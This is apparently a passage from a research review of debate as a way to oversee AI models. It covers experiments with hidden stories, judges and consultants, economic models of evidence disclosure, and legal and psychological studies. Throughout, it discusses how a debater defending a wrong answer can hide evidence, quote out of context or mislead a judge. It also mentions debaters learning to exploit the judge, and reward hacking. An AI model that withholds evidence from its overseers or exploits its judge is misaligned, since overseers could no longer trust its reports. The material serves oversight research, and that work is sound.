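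If an agent sees a symptom that favours appendicitis by 2 to 1, but two colleagues' diagnoses of diverticulitis together favour that option by 4 to 1, diverticulitis is twice as likely and the agent should go with its colleagues. Across three such tasks, nine models chose the likelier option 85–100% of the time.

The models relied too much on others when the evidence was weak. The researchers estimated how heavily the models weighed each source, with 1 as the correct weight. When each clue and each colleague was right only 55% of the time, the models gave colleagues a weight of 1.55 and their own clue 0.81. When the sources were right 70% of the time, they gave colleagues 0.71 and their own clue 0.85.

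The calculation also assumes that the colleagues reached their diagnoses independently. If one copied the other, their two diagnoses count as one, and the two illnesses are equally likely. Agents that have read one another's answers, or that started from the same facts, are closer to the copying case. The agent would then be wrong to treat the majority's answers as separate pieces of evidence against its private clue.

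Hidden profiles such as those in HiddenBench may have no dissenter for the majority to persuade, so experiments on divided groups are an imperfect guide to them.

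## Debate when both debaters can see the evidence and the judge cannot

When two debaters have read the same document and the judge has not, either can quote a passage that the other would rather leave out. One of the debaters usually has a reason to bring up a fact, whereas in a committee it can go unmentioned because nobody happens to raise it.

Even an important fact stays hidden if neither debater gains by showing it. In the holiday debate from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob may both know that Hawaii is warm and, for an American, needs no passport. But a debater who switches from their own answer, Alaska or Bali, to Hawaii loses, so neither mentions Hawaii. Debaters also have limited space, which they fill with whatever they expect to persuade the judge. Finally, a debater may fail to notice a fact that favours them, which was a common problem in the experiments on text.

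### Revealing pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea with their game of revealing pixels from a handwritten digit. They trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise a digit from four or six random pixels. One player then argued for the true digit and the other against it. Both players were programs that chose pixels by searching thousands of possible continuations and checking how the judge would respond, so the results approximate very strong play.

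| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit | Debate, liar must first name one wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar name a digit first had a large effect, because the liar could no longer change its claim as the debaters revealed pixels. But it also made the judge's task easier by leaving only two digits to compare instead of ten. The middle column is therefore the fairer comparison with the judge alone. In that column, debate added 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six.

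Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues blame a rule that let the players reveal only pixels belonging to the digit. When the liar claimed an 8, both players could see a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, but the rule prevented the honest player from showing it to the judge.

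"AI Safety via Debate" also describes an informal version with people, who debated in ordinary language whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel, yet lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can take her claim as true. An informed opponent can therefore make a claim credible without anyone showing the evidence for it.

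### Judges with a few minutes to read

The first experiments with text found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. People who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, each with short snippets from the text. Judges who had limited time to scan the text did no better with these arguments than without them.

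Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. These differences were not statistically significant.

Judges in the follow-up saw the snippets whether or not they saw the arguments, so the experiment measured what arguments add once each side has picked out its evidence. The arguments added nothing, though Parrish and colleagues had found in the first study that the snippets themselves made judges more accurate.

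### Stories the judge never sees

Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used QuALITY questions about science fiction stories but did not let the judge read the stories. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. Judges could question the debaters and chose when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. The researchers also ran sessions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters.

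Khan and colleagues used similar questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert and both people and AI models as judges. Their sessions lasted three rounds. Consultants could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so judges read about the same amount in both conditions.

| Experts and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human experts, human judges | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92% |
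| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 experts, human judges | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo experts, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo experts, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Some of these baselines are estimates. Michael and colleagues had no group that answered without help, but nearly all their judges started out close to 50–50. The team estimated the ceiling from debaters' ratings of whether the official answers were correct. Khan and colleagues' 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions.

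Debate beat consultancy in every row except the one with GPT-4 as the expert, probably because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. When GPT-4 was a consultant defending a wrong answer, judges saw through it 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human consultants. An opponent adds little when the consultant is already unconvincing. Khan and colleagues found the same relationship when they made their models more persuasive, which made judges less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate.

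### How much of the story comes out

In the debates between people that Michael and colleagues ran, quotations revealed an average of 3.5% of the story to judges, compared with 5.8% in consultancies, yet debate judges chose the right answer more often. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants need more quotations because judges have no other reason to believe them, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility if the opponent cannot refute it. The unspent pixel in the game with cats and dogs has the same effect.

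GPT-4 quoted even less new text, about 127 characters per round of debate compared with 362 for human debaters. Its new quotes came to roughly 1.7% of a story over a whole session, and about a third of everything it quoted had already appeared in the debate.

Both teams also reviewed the sessions in which human judges chose wrongly, and recorded what caused each error. An error could have several causes, so the percentages overlap.

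| Cause of the mistake | Michael: consultancy | Michael: debate | Khan: consultancy | Khan: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from an expert defending the wrong answer | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Expert defending the right answer used the evidence badly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |

The figures from Michael and colleagues rest on only about 25 mistakes in each condition, but the two studies agree. Evidence in consultancy mostly stayed hidden because the consultant wanted to hide it, whereas in debate the expert who would have gained from a passage often failed to use it. Khan and colleagues found that the story often contained a quotation that would have settled the question, but the debater who needed it chose a different one or repeated one already used.

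Better debaters should make fewer mistakes of this kind, while better consultants should become harder to catch. But in at least a quarter of the debates the judge got wrong, the judge had overlooked something already in the transcript, and finding more evidence would not fix that.

In the tests by Khan and colleagues, AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and the weaker judges became clearly less accurate after that. Longer discussions can improve the decisions of human committees, where private facts come up late, but debaters have a strong incentive to open with their best evidence.

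### Verified quotations

A judge who cannot see the story cannot tell whether a debater is inventing quotations from it. Khan and colleagues therefore used software to compare each quotation with the text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The software labeled exact matches "verified" and everything else "unverified". Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations, but AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones too.

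Quotations helped the judge more than arguments did. An AI judge was most accurate when experts could give only quotations, less accurate when they gave quotations with arguments, and least accurate when they gave arguments alone. This held for both debate and consultancy, so free text gave an expert with a wrong answer more room to mislead. Human judges seem to have understood this, since 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. Parrish and colleagues similarly found that snippets helped their judges but arguments did not.

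Khan and colleagues say their findings apply only to debates in which the debaters can offer verified evidence. They warn that without it, a debater could make up a story that supports the wrong answer. An informed opponent would object, but the judge would have only one debater's word against the other's.

The verification software checks that quoted words are in the story, but a debater can still quote them out of context. Quotations also cannot easily show that something is absent. In one debate collected by Parrish and colleagues, the question was what an alien ship mainly cared about. One writer argued that it was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters, and another replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no single passage can prove. A debater can ask the opponent for a quotation about bounty hunters, and Khan and colleagues instructed their debaters to point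 out when the other side had offered none. Even so, they judged that the right answer had been hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the mistaken debates.

### Other texts, and experts who choose their side

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, checked whether these results held beyond one set of stories. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the experts, and four models of different strengths played the judge. Three of the nine tasks had a text that the judge could not see: QuALITY stories in one, Wikipedia articles in another, and experts' explanations of difficult science questions in the third.

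On these three tasks combined, debate made judges more accurate than consultancy or no help did, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which was no more accurate with debate than without help. But every judge did best when it could read the text itself, so debate is a poor substitute for reading when a supervisor has the document and the time to read it.

Kenton and colleagues also let the expert choose which answer to argue for. With the text in front of it, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always believed a single consultant would have been right just as often. On these tasks, judges were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. Debate was much better at exposing the expert's wrong choices, but it also made judges doubt its correct choices more often. Some of debate's lead in the earlier experiments therefore came from comparing it with consultants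 who had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

### When nothing is hidden

The other six tasks covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On the five text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate. Gemini 1.0 Pro did not, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate beat the best single-model method on only one of ten benchmarks.

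These experiments used models that are now far behind the best ones. Elasky and colleagues revisited the question in 2026 with newer models, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. A weaker judge heard from a proposer and a critic, then decided whether the proposed solution was correct. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions. They also read samples of the correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution for itself.

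| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

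The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in the three pairs where debate helped, but not in the other two. In those two pairs, the judges also checked less after the critic gave its opinion, which they treated as testimony to summarise. Because the critic's lack of advantage and the judges' reduced checking occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

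Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate. Debate helped because a second model looked for faults and gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail. The critic helped in this way even though nothing was hidden from the judge.

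Other work suggests that adversarial debate suits some judges better than others. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants work through their disagreements step by step instead of competing. This did 6.3% better than debate on average with the weakest judge, but debate was ahead by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. The comparison covers only one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

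Debate was originally meant as a way to train models, and researchers have also begun to use it that way. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the hidden stories for this training, and judges became about 4% more accurate, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted. In the other, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

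### Whether hidden text makes debate look good

A judge who has not read a story knows almost nothing about it, so nearly any genuine quotation will help. Elasky and colleagues note that some of the gains when the text is hidden from the judge may come from retrieving evidence rather than checking answers better. Kenton and colleagues add that people will differ from superhuman AI in reasoning and other abilities, as well as in what they have read. They also doubt that human supervisors will always have a tool for verifying quotations.

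These objections are right about the comparison with no help. The improvement from 48% to 76% mostly reflects that the judge could not have answered without the story. The comparison with consultancy is harder to dismiss, because the consultant had the same story, quotation tool and total word limit, yet judges did worse. But consultants had to defend one side, so a better control would be a single model that has to quote the best passages for both answers. Michael, Khan and Kenton and their colleagues did not include one, so it is unclear how much of the benefit requires two opponents.

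Researchers also have good reasons to hide the text from the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that this leaves the judge's reasoning abilities intact, so researchers can study a knowledge gap without using a judge that reasons badly. Khan and colleagues add that a judge that can see everything may ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge.

To test whether debate brings out evidence, researchers have to keep that evidence from the judge. Experiments with hidden stories do this, so they are a fair test of disclosure. They show that two informed opponents can bring out enough of a long text for a judge to decide well. They provide much less evidence about whether a judge can supervise reasoning it could not do itself. The results from Elasky and colleagues are more relevant to that question.

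### If only one debater had read the story

An informed opponent helps the judge by producing evidence the other side leaves out, and when it leaves a claim unchallenged, that claim becomes more believable. An opponent that has not read the story cannot quote the missing passages, and its silence is no evidence of whether a claim is true. The 84% and 88% accuracy that human judges reached in debates is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy when only one debater has the evidence.

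Consultancy is a closer match, since one expert has the whole story and the judge has to question that expert. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants defending a wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time. An uninformed opponent might ask better questions than the judge or spot contradictions, but none of the experiments with hidden stories tested this.

Verified quotations would still work, because the software checks them against the document and does not need the opponent to confirm them. A debater with a decisive passage could prove that it exists. But the software does not reveal passages that a debater chooses not to quote. Khan and colleagues describe judges who pressed a consultant for contrary evidence, got none, and could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or there was none to find.

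## Debate when only one debater has the evidence

Suppose two models debate whether a bridge is safe, and only the debater arguing that it is safe has read the inspection report, which describes a crack in a support. Mentioning the crack would probably hurt that debater's case. Its opponent would benefit from mentioning the crack but doesn't know about it. Whether the crack affects the verdict therefore depends on what the judge infers from the first debater's silence, and on whether anyone can uncover the crack by asking questions.

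Economists and legal scholars have worked on this problem since the 1970s, with sellers and litigants in mind.

### When silence gives the evidence away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a party that can prove its facts may end up revealing even the unfavourable ones, which economists call unravelling.

Suppose the inspection report gives the bridge a safety score of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, all equally likely. The debater can show the report or withhold it, but cannot forge it. The judge knows that the debater has the report, and the debater wants the judge's estimate of the score to be as high as possible.

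1. If the debater always kept quiet, the judge would expect an average score of 50. A debater with a 75 or a 100 does better by showing the report.
2. Once the judge expects that, silence means 0, 25 or 50, which averages 25. A debater with a 50 now shows the report too.
3. Silence then means 0 or 25, which averages 12.5, so a debater with a 25 also shows it.
4. Only a debater with a 0 still keeps quiet, and the judge knows what that silence means.

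The argument requires that the judge can verify the evidence, that showing it costs nothing, and that the judge knows the debater has it. Checked quotations meet the first condition. The last condition often fails, and Dye and Shavell showed in the 1980s that a party can then hide bad evidence. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) builds on their work.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the debater never received the report. Out of 100 debates, 40 debaters have nothing to show, 12 have a score of 0 and 12 have a score of 25. If all 64 keep quiet, the judge's best estimate after silence is (40 × 50 + 12 × 0 + 12 × 25) / 64, or about 36. A debater with a 0 or a 25 therefore gains by keeping quiet, because the judge can't distinguish it from one that has no report. The unravelling stops at 50, because a debater with that score or higher does better by showing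 it.

A judge who knows the evidence exists still has to draw the right conclusion from not seeing it. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unravelling in the laboratory, and *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) cites the results as evidence that people are not sceptical enough about what they have not seen. Unravelling also requires the parties to work through a chain of reasoning. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann found virtually full disclosure when disclosing cost little and participants in effect decided one after another. Both conditions reduce how far ahead each person has to think.

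### What an informed opponent adds

An opponent who knows the facts can make up for a judge's lack of suspicion. According to *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008), Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1986 that even an unsophisticated decision-maker will reach a fully informed decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This works only if the party who would gain from revealing a fact also knows it.

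In a small example, two answers, X and Y, are equally likely to be true. The debater for X holds proof of the true answer with probability *q*, and the debater for Y holds it with probability *r*. Each debater shows the proof only if it supports their own answer. The judge therefore sees proof with probability *q* when X is true and *r* when Y is true, for an average of (*q* + *r*)/2.

A judge who ignores silence and guesses whenever no proof appears is right with probability

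(*q* + *r*)/2 + ½ × [1 − (*q* + *r*)/2] = 1/2 + (*q* + *r*)/4.

When neither debater presents proof, the judge does best to rule against the debater who was more likely to have it. A judge who does this is right with probability 1/2 + max(*q*, *r*)/2, compared with 1/2 + min(*q*, *r*)/2 for a judge who rules against the other debater.

| Chance that the debater for X has proof | Chance that the debater for Y has proof | Judge ignores silence | Judge reads silence correctly | Judge suspects the wrong debater |
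|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An informed opponent can therefore take the place of a sceptical judge. When both debaters are equally likely to have proof, the judge learns nothing from silence and can safely ignore it. But if the debater for Y never has proof, all the scepticism has to come from the judge, and a judge who doubts the wrong debater does worse than one who doubts neither.

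Scepticism also changes which debater wrongly loses more often. In the top row, a judge who reads silence correctly never errs when Y is true. When X is true, that judge errs whenever X's debater has no proof, which is 20% of the time. A judge who guesses errs 50% of the time when Y is true and 10% when X is true. The sceptical rule depends on the two answers starting out equally likely. If X starts out 90% likely, silence from its debater lowers that only to 64%, so the judge should still choose X.

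The economist Hyun Song Shin argued in 1998 that an arbitrator can do better by listening to opposed parties than by investigating. Suppose the judge in the example investigates alone and finds proof as often as the two debaters do on average, which is 40% of the time in the top row. That judge is right in 70% of cases, compared with 90% for a judge who hears the debaters and interprets their silence correctly. The advantage comes from knowing which debater should have had proof, so it disappears if the judge ignores silence.

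*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* reports that later theory found opposition brings out information in many settings but not all. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) identify conditions under which a penalty for disclosing evidence makes each party disclose less when the other discloses more. Adding a second party can then leave the decision-maker worse off. Word limits impose such a penalty in AI debate, because quoting a document leaves a debater less room for everything else. If the penalty is for concealing evidence instead, disclosure by one party encourages disclosure by the other.

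Boudreau and McCubbins tested competition between two informed experts by showing two participants the answer to a mathematics problem with two options. One expert earned money if the listeners answered correctly and the other earned money if they did not, but the listeners didn't know which was which. Each expert named an option. In theory the listeners should have ignored them both, yet they did better than people who answered alone. The gain came from the problems where both experts told the truth, since listeners assumed that an answer both experts gave was correct. That assumption is much less reliable if one expert is guessing, because the two may agree by luck.

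### How advocates select facts

Law students presenting evidence in an experiment behaved much as the example assumes. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 of them to act as attorneys in a case about a tavern stabbing. The students bought facts at a rising price and then chose which to pass on to the judge. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on the verdict. The researchers told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

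The neutral students passed on almost the same mix of facts they had found, while the partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients. When partisans faced another partisan and only 25% of the facts they found helped their side, roughly 86% of the facts they presented did, according to the researchers' index of bias.

The researchers then combined the students into pairs to see what a judge would receive from both sides.

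| Pair | Facts split 50–50 | Only 25% of facts favour one side |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral attorneys | about 50% | about 25% |
| One partisan, one neutral | 60% for the partisan | 33% for the partisan |
| Two partisans | about 50% | 36% for the weaker side |

The biases of two opposing partisans cancelled out when the evidence was balanced. When the evidence favored one side, the pair made the weaker side look stronger than it was, partly because partisans with weak cases bought more facts. Every kind of pair presented between 18 and 20 different facts, so opposition did not bring out more in total.

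Both attorneys in these pairs drew on the same pool of facts. If the partisan with the weak case had been the judge's only source, the judge would have seen only the 86% selection. Even a neutral colleague with access to all the facts did not fully offset the partisan's selection.

Competition has a similar effect within groups. Toma and Butera gave groups of three a hidden profile and had them either cooperate or compete. Members who competed withheld more of their private facts, but not significantly more of the shared ones, which others could have mentioned anyway. Competing groups also made worse decisions, which was statistically accounted for by members' reluctance to give up their first preferences, but not by withholding. In oversight debate, a stubborn debater does less direct harm because somebody else decides, but withholding is just as harmful.

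### Who should ask the questions

Legal systems differ in who brings out the facts. In adversarial procedure, the two sides decide what to present and the judge mostly listens. In inquisitorial procedure, the judge investigates and asks the questions. Oversight debate is mainly adversarial, although some versions let the judge question the debaters.

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, compared the two procedures in a situation very similar to the bridge case. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022), in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*, describe the design. A referee had to decide between "Mr. Right", who deserved to win, and "Mr. Wrong", who held a fact that discredited his own case. In party-led sessions, the referee stayed passive until the decision.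 In judge-led sessions, the referee controlled the search for facts and the parties served only as witnesses.

Block and colleagues also varied what Mr. Right knew. In the private condition, only Mr. Wrong knew anything about the damaging fact. In the correlated condition, Mr. Right received a clue to what it was.

| | Procedure that revealed more hidden facts | Procedure that gave more accurate decisions |
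|---|---|---|
| Private: only Mr. Wrong knows | Judge-led | Judge-led |
| Correlated: Mr. Right has a clue | Party-led | Party-led |

Mr. Right presumably knew what to ask because he had a clue, while a referee investigating without one had to search more widely. An opponent without a clue has no such advantage over the judge, who at least wants the truth. In the bridge debate, an opponent who had seen an invoice for crack-monitoring equipment would have a correlated clue, as Mr. Right did.

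In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), two of the researchers, Block and Parker, looked separately at the sessions in which the fact stayed hidden. They found that the referees did not draw the inferences from silence that Shin's model predicts. Referees in party-led sessions were also more inclined to split the money equally. Similarly, a judge who ignores silence in the example with X and Y stays at 50–50. Guerra and colleagues report that judge-led decisions were more accurate when the fact stayed hidden, although Shin's model had suggested the opposite.

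Other experiments compare the two procedures on different measures. Thibaut and colleagues found in 1972 that a decision-maker's initial bias had less influence on the verdict when two people presented the facts than when one did. Guerra and colleagues found that when the judge had more control, people spent less on litigation and careful defendants won more often. But their design gave the side with the stronger case an advantage that grew with the judge's control, so they assumed that judges find the truth and their results cannot show how well judges do it.

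Someone supervising a capable model may have a harder job than the laboratory referees. Like the coordinator in Park and colleagues' tests, the supervisor may not know enough to ask about every relevant fact.

### An opponent who can only cross-examine

An opponent with no evidence can still challenge the other side's silence by saying, "If the bridge were safe, you would have shown us the report." This may make an unsuspicious judge sceptical. But the opponent has the same reason to say it whether or not a report exists, so the accusation itself is no evidence either way.

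Fluet and Lanzi examine what questioning adds in a model where a plaintiff and a defendant each search for evidence and choose what to show. There is always a piece of weak evidence, and sometimes also a decisive one. If the plaintiff shows only the weak piece and the defendant shows nothing, the judge cannot tell whether the plaintiff is hiding the decisive piece. The defendant's lawyer can then ask questions that provide some information about this but never settle it.

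The lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail the questioning whether or not the plaintiff is honest, so the lawyer makes the questions as hard as they can be while failure still persuades the judge. When a plaintiff fails, the judge would then be right equally often ruling for either side. Cross-examination alone therefore leaves accuracy unchanged for any given amount of evidence, and only moves some of the mistakes from one side to the other.

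Cross-examination also discourages both sides from looking for evidence, because the plaintiff's evidence is less likely to win the case and the defendant can rely on questioning instead. The remedy is redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's lawyer asks further questions so that an honest witness can explain a bad answer. Fluet and Lanzi prove that, for a given amount of evidence, using both rounds to extract information from the plaintiff minimises errors.

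The table applies this to their numerical example, in which half of all cases include decisive evidence and the weak evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. The search and failure rates in the first two rows are theirs. The accuracy figures and the last row follow from their equations.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Dishonest plaintiffs who fail | Correct verdicts |
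|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination, then redirect | 84% | 41% | 5% | 54% | 77.4% |

With cross-examination alone, the judge believes far too few honest plaintiffs, and the fall in accuracy comes entirely from reduced searching. Redirect corrects most of this, but accuracy ends up less than one percentage point higher than with no questioning. Other numbers would change the balance between better questioning and weaker searching.

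Based on the model, oversight debates might work better if a debater could answer after its opponent accused it of hiding something, or if the judge asked the follow-up questions. The effect on searching matters only if debaters look for evidence themselves, for instance with a search tool. In the model, witnesses answer truthfully, but an AI debater trying to win might not.

### Equal space for unequal evidence

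Debates usually give both sides the same number of words, which can mislead a judge who takes the evidence at face value. Cao and Sun illustrate this with two advocates who each hold many findings. One wants the judge's estimate to be high and the other wants it low. For each advocate, a fifth of the findings are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. The judge averages the findings the advocates show.

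If both advocates fill equal space, one with only 9s and the other with only 4s, the judge estimates 6.5. The 9s are rare, but the advocate who wants a high estimate has enough of them to fill its half of the record.

Cao and Sun's solution is to give every finding its own slot in advance and leave it empty if the finding's owner withholds it. One advocate fills a fifth of its slots with 9s, and the other fills four-fifths of its slots with 4s. The judge sees 9s and 4s in their true proportions and reaches an estimate of 5, even though both advocates have hidden everything that hurts their case.

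This works because each advocate can show what the other hides. If only the advocate who wants a high estimate has any findings, the judge sees only 9s, and a judge who averages just those concludes 9, with or without slots. But the slots let the judge see how many findings were withheld. A judge who counts each empty slot as a neutral 5 gets 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8, and one who realises that every empty slot is a withheld 4 gets 5. The neutral value works well here partly because it happens to equal the true average.

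Even with two informed advocates, equal slots give the right answer only if the findings that favour each side are equally far from the truth on average. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compared a judge who relies on the most favourable evidence from each side with one who takes a neutral sample, and found that neither method is always better. Averaging the findings also cannot settle many debate questions, such as whether a bridge is safe, because a single crack can make it unsafe however many other findings are good.

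### AI debaters with different documents

No published experiment on oversight debate appears to give the two debaters different documents. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, both debaters can read the story they are debating, and only the judge cannot. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) initially assumes that debaters know everything relevant about the world, but lists debaters with different, imperfect observations as a variation to study. It describes this variation as especially relevant to questions about human preferences, such as which restaurant somebody would like.

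A recent experiment comes closer to a trial but gives both sides the same evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models accuse different suspects in a crime story. Each first presents facts that favour its side, then argues from them, then rebuts the other. Both must draw on a fixed pool of evidence and may not invent anything. They may not introduce new evidence in their rebuttals, so a debater that notices a misleading omission at that stage cannot supply the missing fact, even though the fact is in the pool.

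*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* acknowledges that the experiments have not shown that debate brings out everything the debaters know, even when both have read the story. The prediction that accuracy falls when only one debater has the decisive document therefore rests on theory and on experiments with people.

Researchers could run a simple, direct test using the existing questions about stories. They would withhold the decisive passage from one debater and vary whether it helps or hurts the debater who still has it. A third version could give the other debater a clue, as Block and colleagues did. Researchers could then compare judges who know which debater has the full story with judges who don't, to measure how much judges learn from a debater's silence.

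### Are two copies of one model in the private or the correlated case?

Developers will often run both debaters on the same model and give them different documents or tools. The important question is whether the opponent knows anything about the particular fact it is missing, even though the copies' shared training might suggest that their information is correlated.

General knowledge gives some help to a copy that has never seen the inspection report. It knows that such reports cover cracks, corrosion and foundations, and it can ask about each, but it doesn't know that this bridge has a crack. A judge running on a similar model could ask the same questions, so the opponent has little of the advantage that Mr. Right got from his clue. So when the evidence is a confidential report or a log file from last week, a debate between two copies is the private case or very close to it.

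Other kinds of evidence differ in how much the debaters share. Both copies may have learned about a well-known published study in training, in which case they share the fact even if only one has the text in front of it. If both can search the same website, the opponent may find the document itself, which raises *r* in the example. If only one can access a company database, *r* stays near zero for anything stored there. Related documents are the clearest example of the correlated case. An opponent with the maintenance budget may notice a large payment for emergency repairs and ask what it was for.

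Developers can test how private the evidence in a particular debate is. They can ask the copy without the document to predict the document's contents, or to name the questions it would put to the other debater, and check whether it does better than the judge would. If it doesn't, the information is private for practical purposes, and Block and colleagues' results favour letting the judge lead the questioning.

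Giving the copies different roles does not change who has the evidence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that receive the same claim and evidence but act as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The sceptic looks for contradictions and unsupported claims, which may reveal a flaw in what has already been presented, but a sceptic without the inspection report still can't produce it. Making the debaters swap sides could help more, since the copy with the report would then sometimes gain by showing it.

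Copies do have one advantage over human litigants, because whoever runs the debate can record which documents each copy opened. Telling the judge this, even without revealing the contents, prevents a debater with a bad report from passing for one with no report. In the top row of the example with X and Y, suppose the judge knows in each debate whether the debater for X has a document that settles the question. If the debater has one and shows nothing, Y must be true. If the debater has none, the judge guesses. This judge is right 90% of the time, the same as a judge who interprets silence correctly without the record, but no longer rules against every honest debater who lacks proof. The error rate is now 10% whether X or Y is true. However, the judge has to know that the document would settle the question, and this is harder to tell from the file name than from the contents.

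## Assigned opposition and real disagreement

In most experiments on oversight debate, researchers tell each debater which answer to defend. The judge then hears a case for each answer, even if the debaters would otherwise have agreed. In committees, members who really disagree have a reason to look harder at the evidence. Psychologists have tested whether people who are only playing opposing roles also look harder, and found that role-playing can bring out more facts without improving the decision.

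### Arguing for each option in turn

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, ran the closest human test of debate roles on a hidden profile. They put 84 students into 28 groups of three, and each group made four decisions, such as which apartment to rent or which applicant to hire as a manager. The first three were hidden profiles and the fourth was a manifest profile. The students knew that their information differed and that one option was clearly best, and they earned a bonus for each correct decision. They had to hand back their written information before the discussion.

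Half the groups talked freely for up to 13 minutes. In the other half, each member spent three minutes arguing for one option, mentioning its strengths and the other options' drawbacks, regardless of which option they preferred. Members then swapped options twice, so that after nine minutes each had argued for all three. They had four more minutes to discuss anything else and agree on a ranking.

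| | Advocacy | Free discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts mentioned, all tasks | 76% | 69% |
| Private facts mentioned, all tasks | 44% | 38% |
| Private facts mentioned, first task | 37% | 40% |
| Private facts mentioned, fourth task | 49% | 35% |
| Hidden profiles solved | 1 of 42 | 5 of 42 |
| Manifest profiles solved | 13 of 14 | 12 of 14 |

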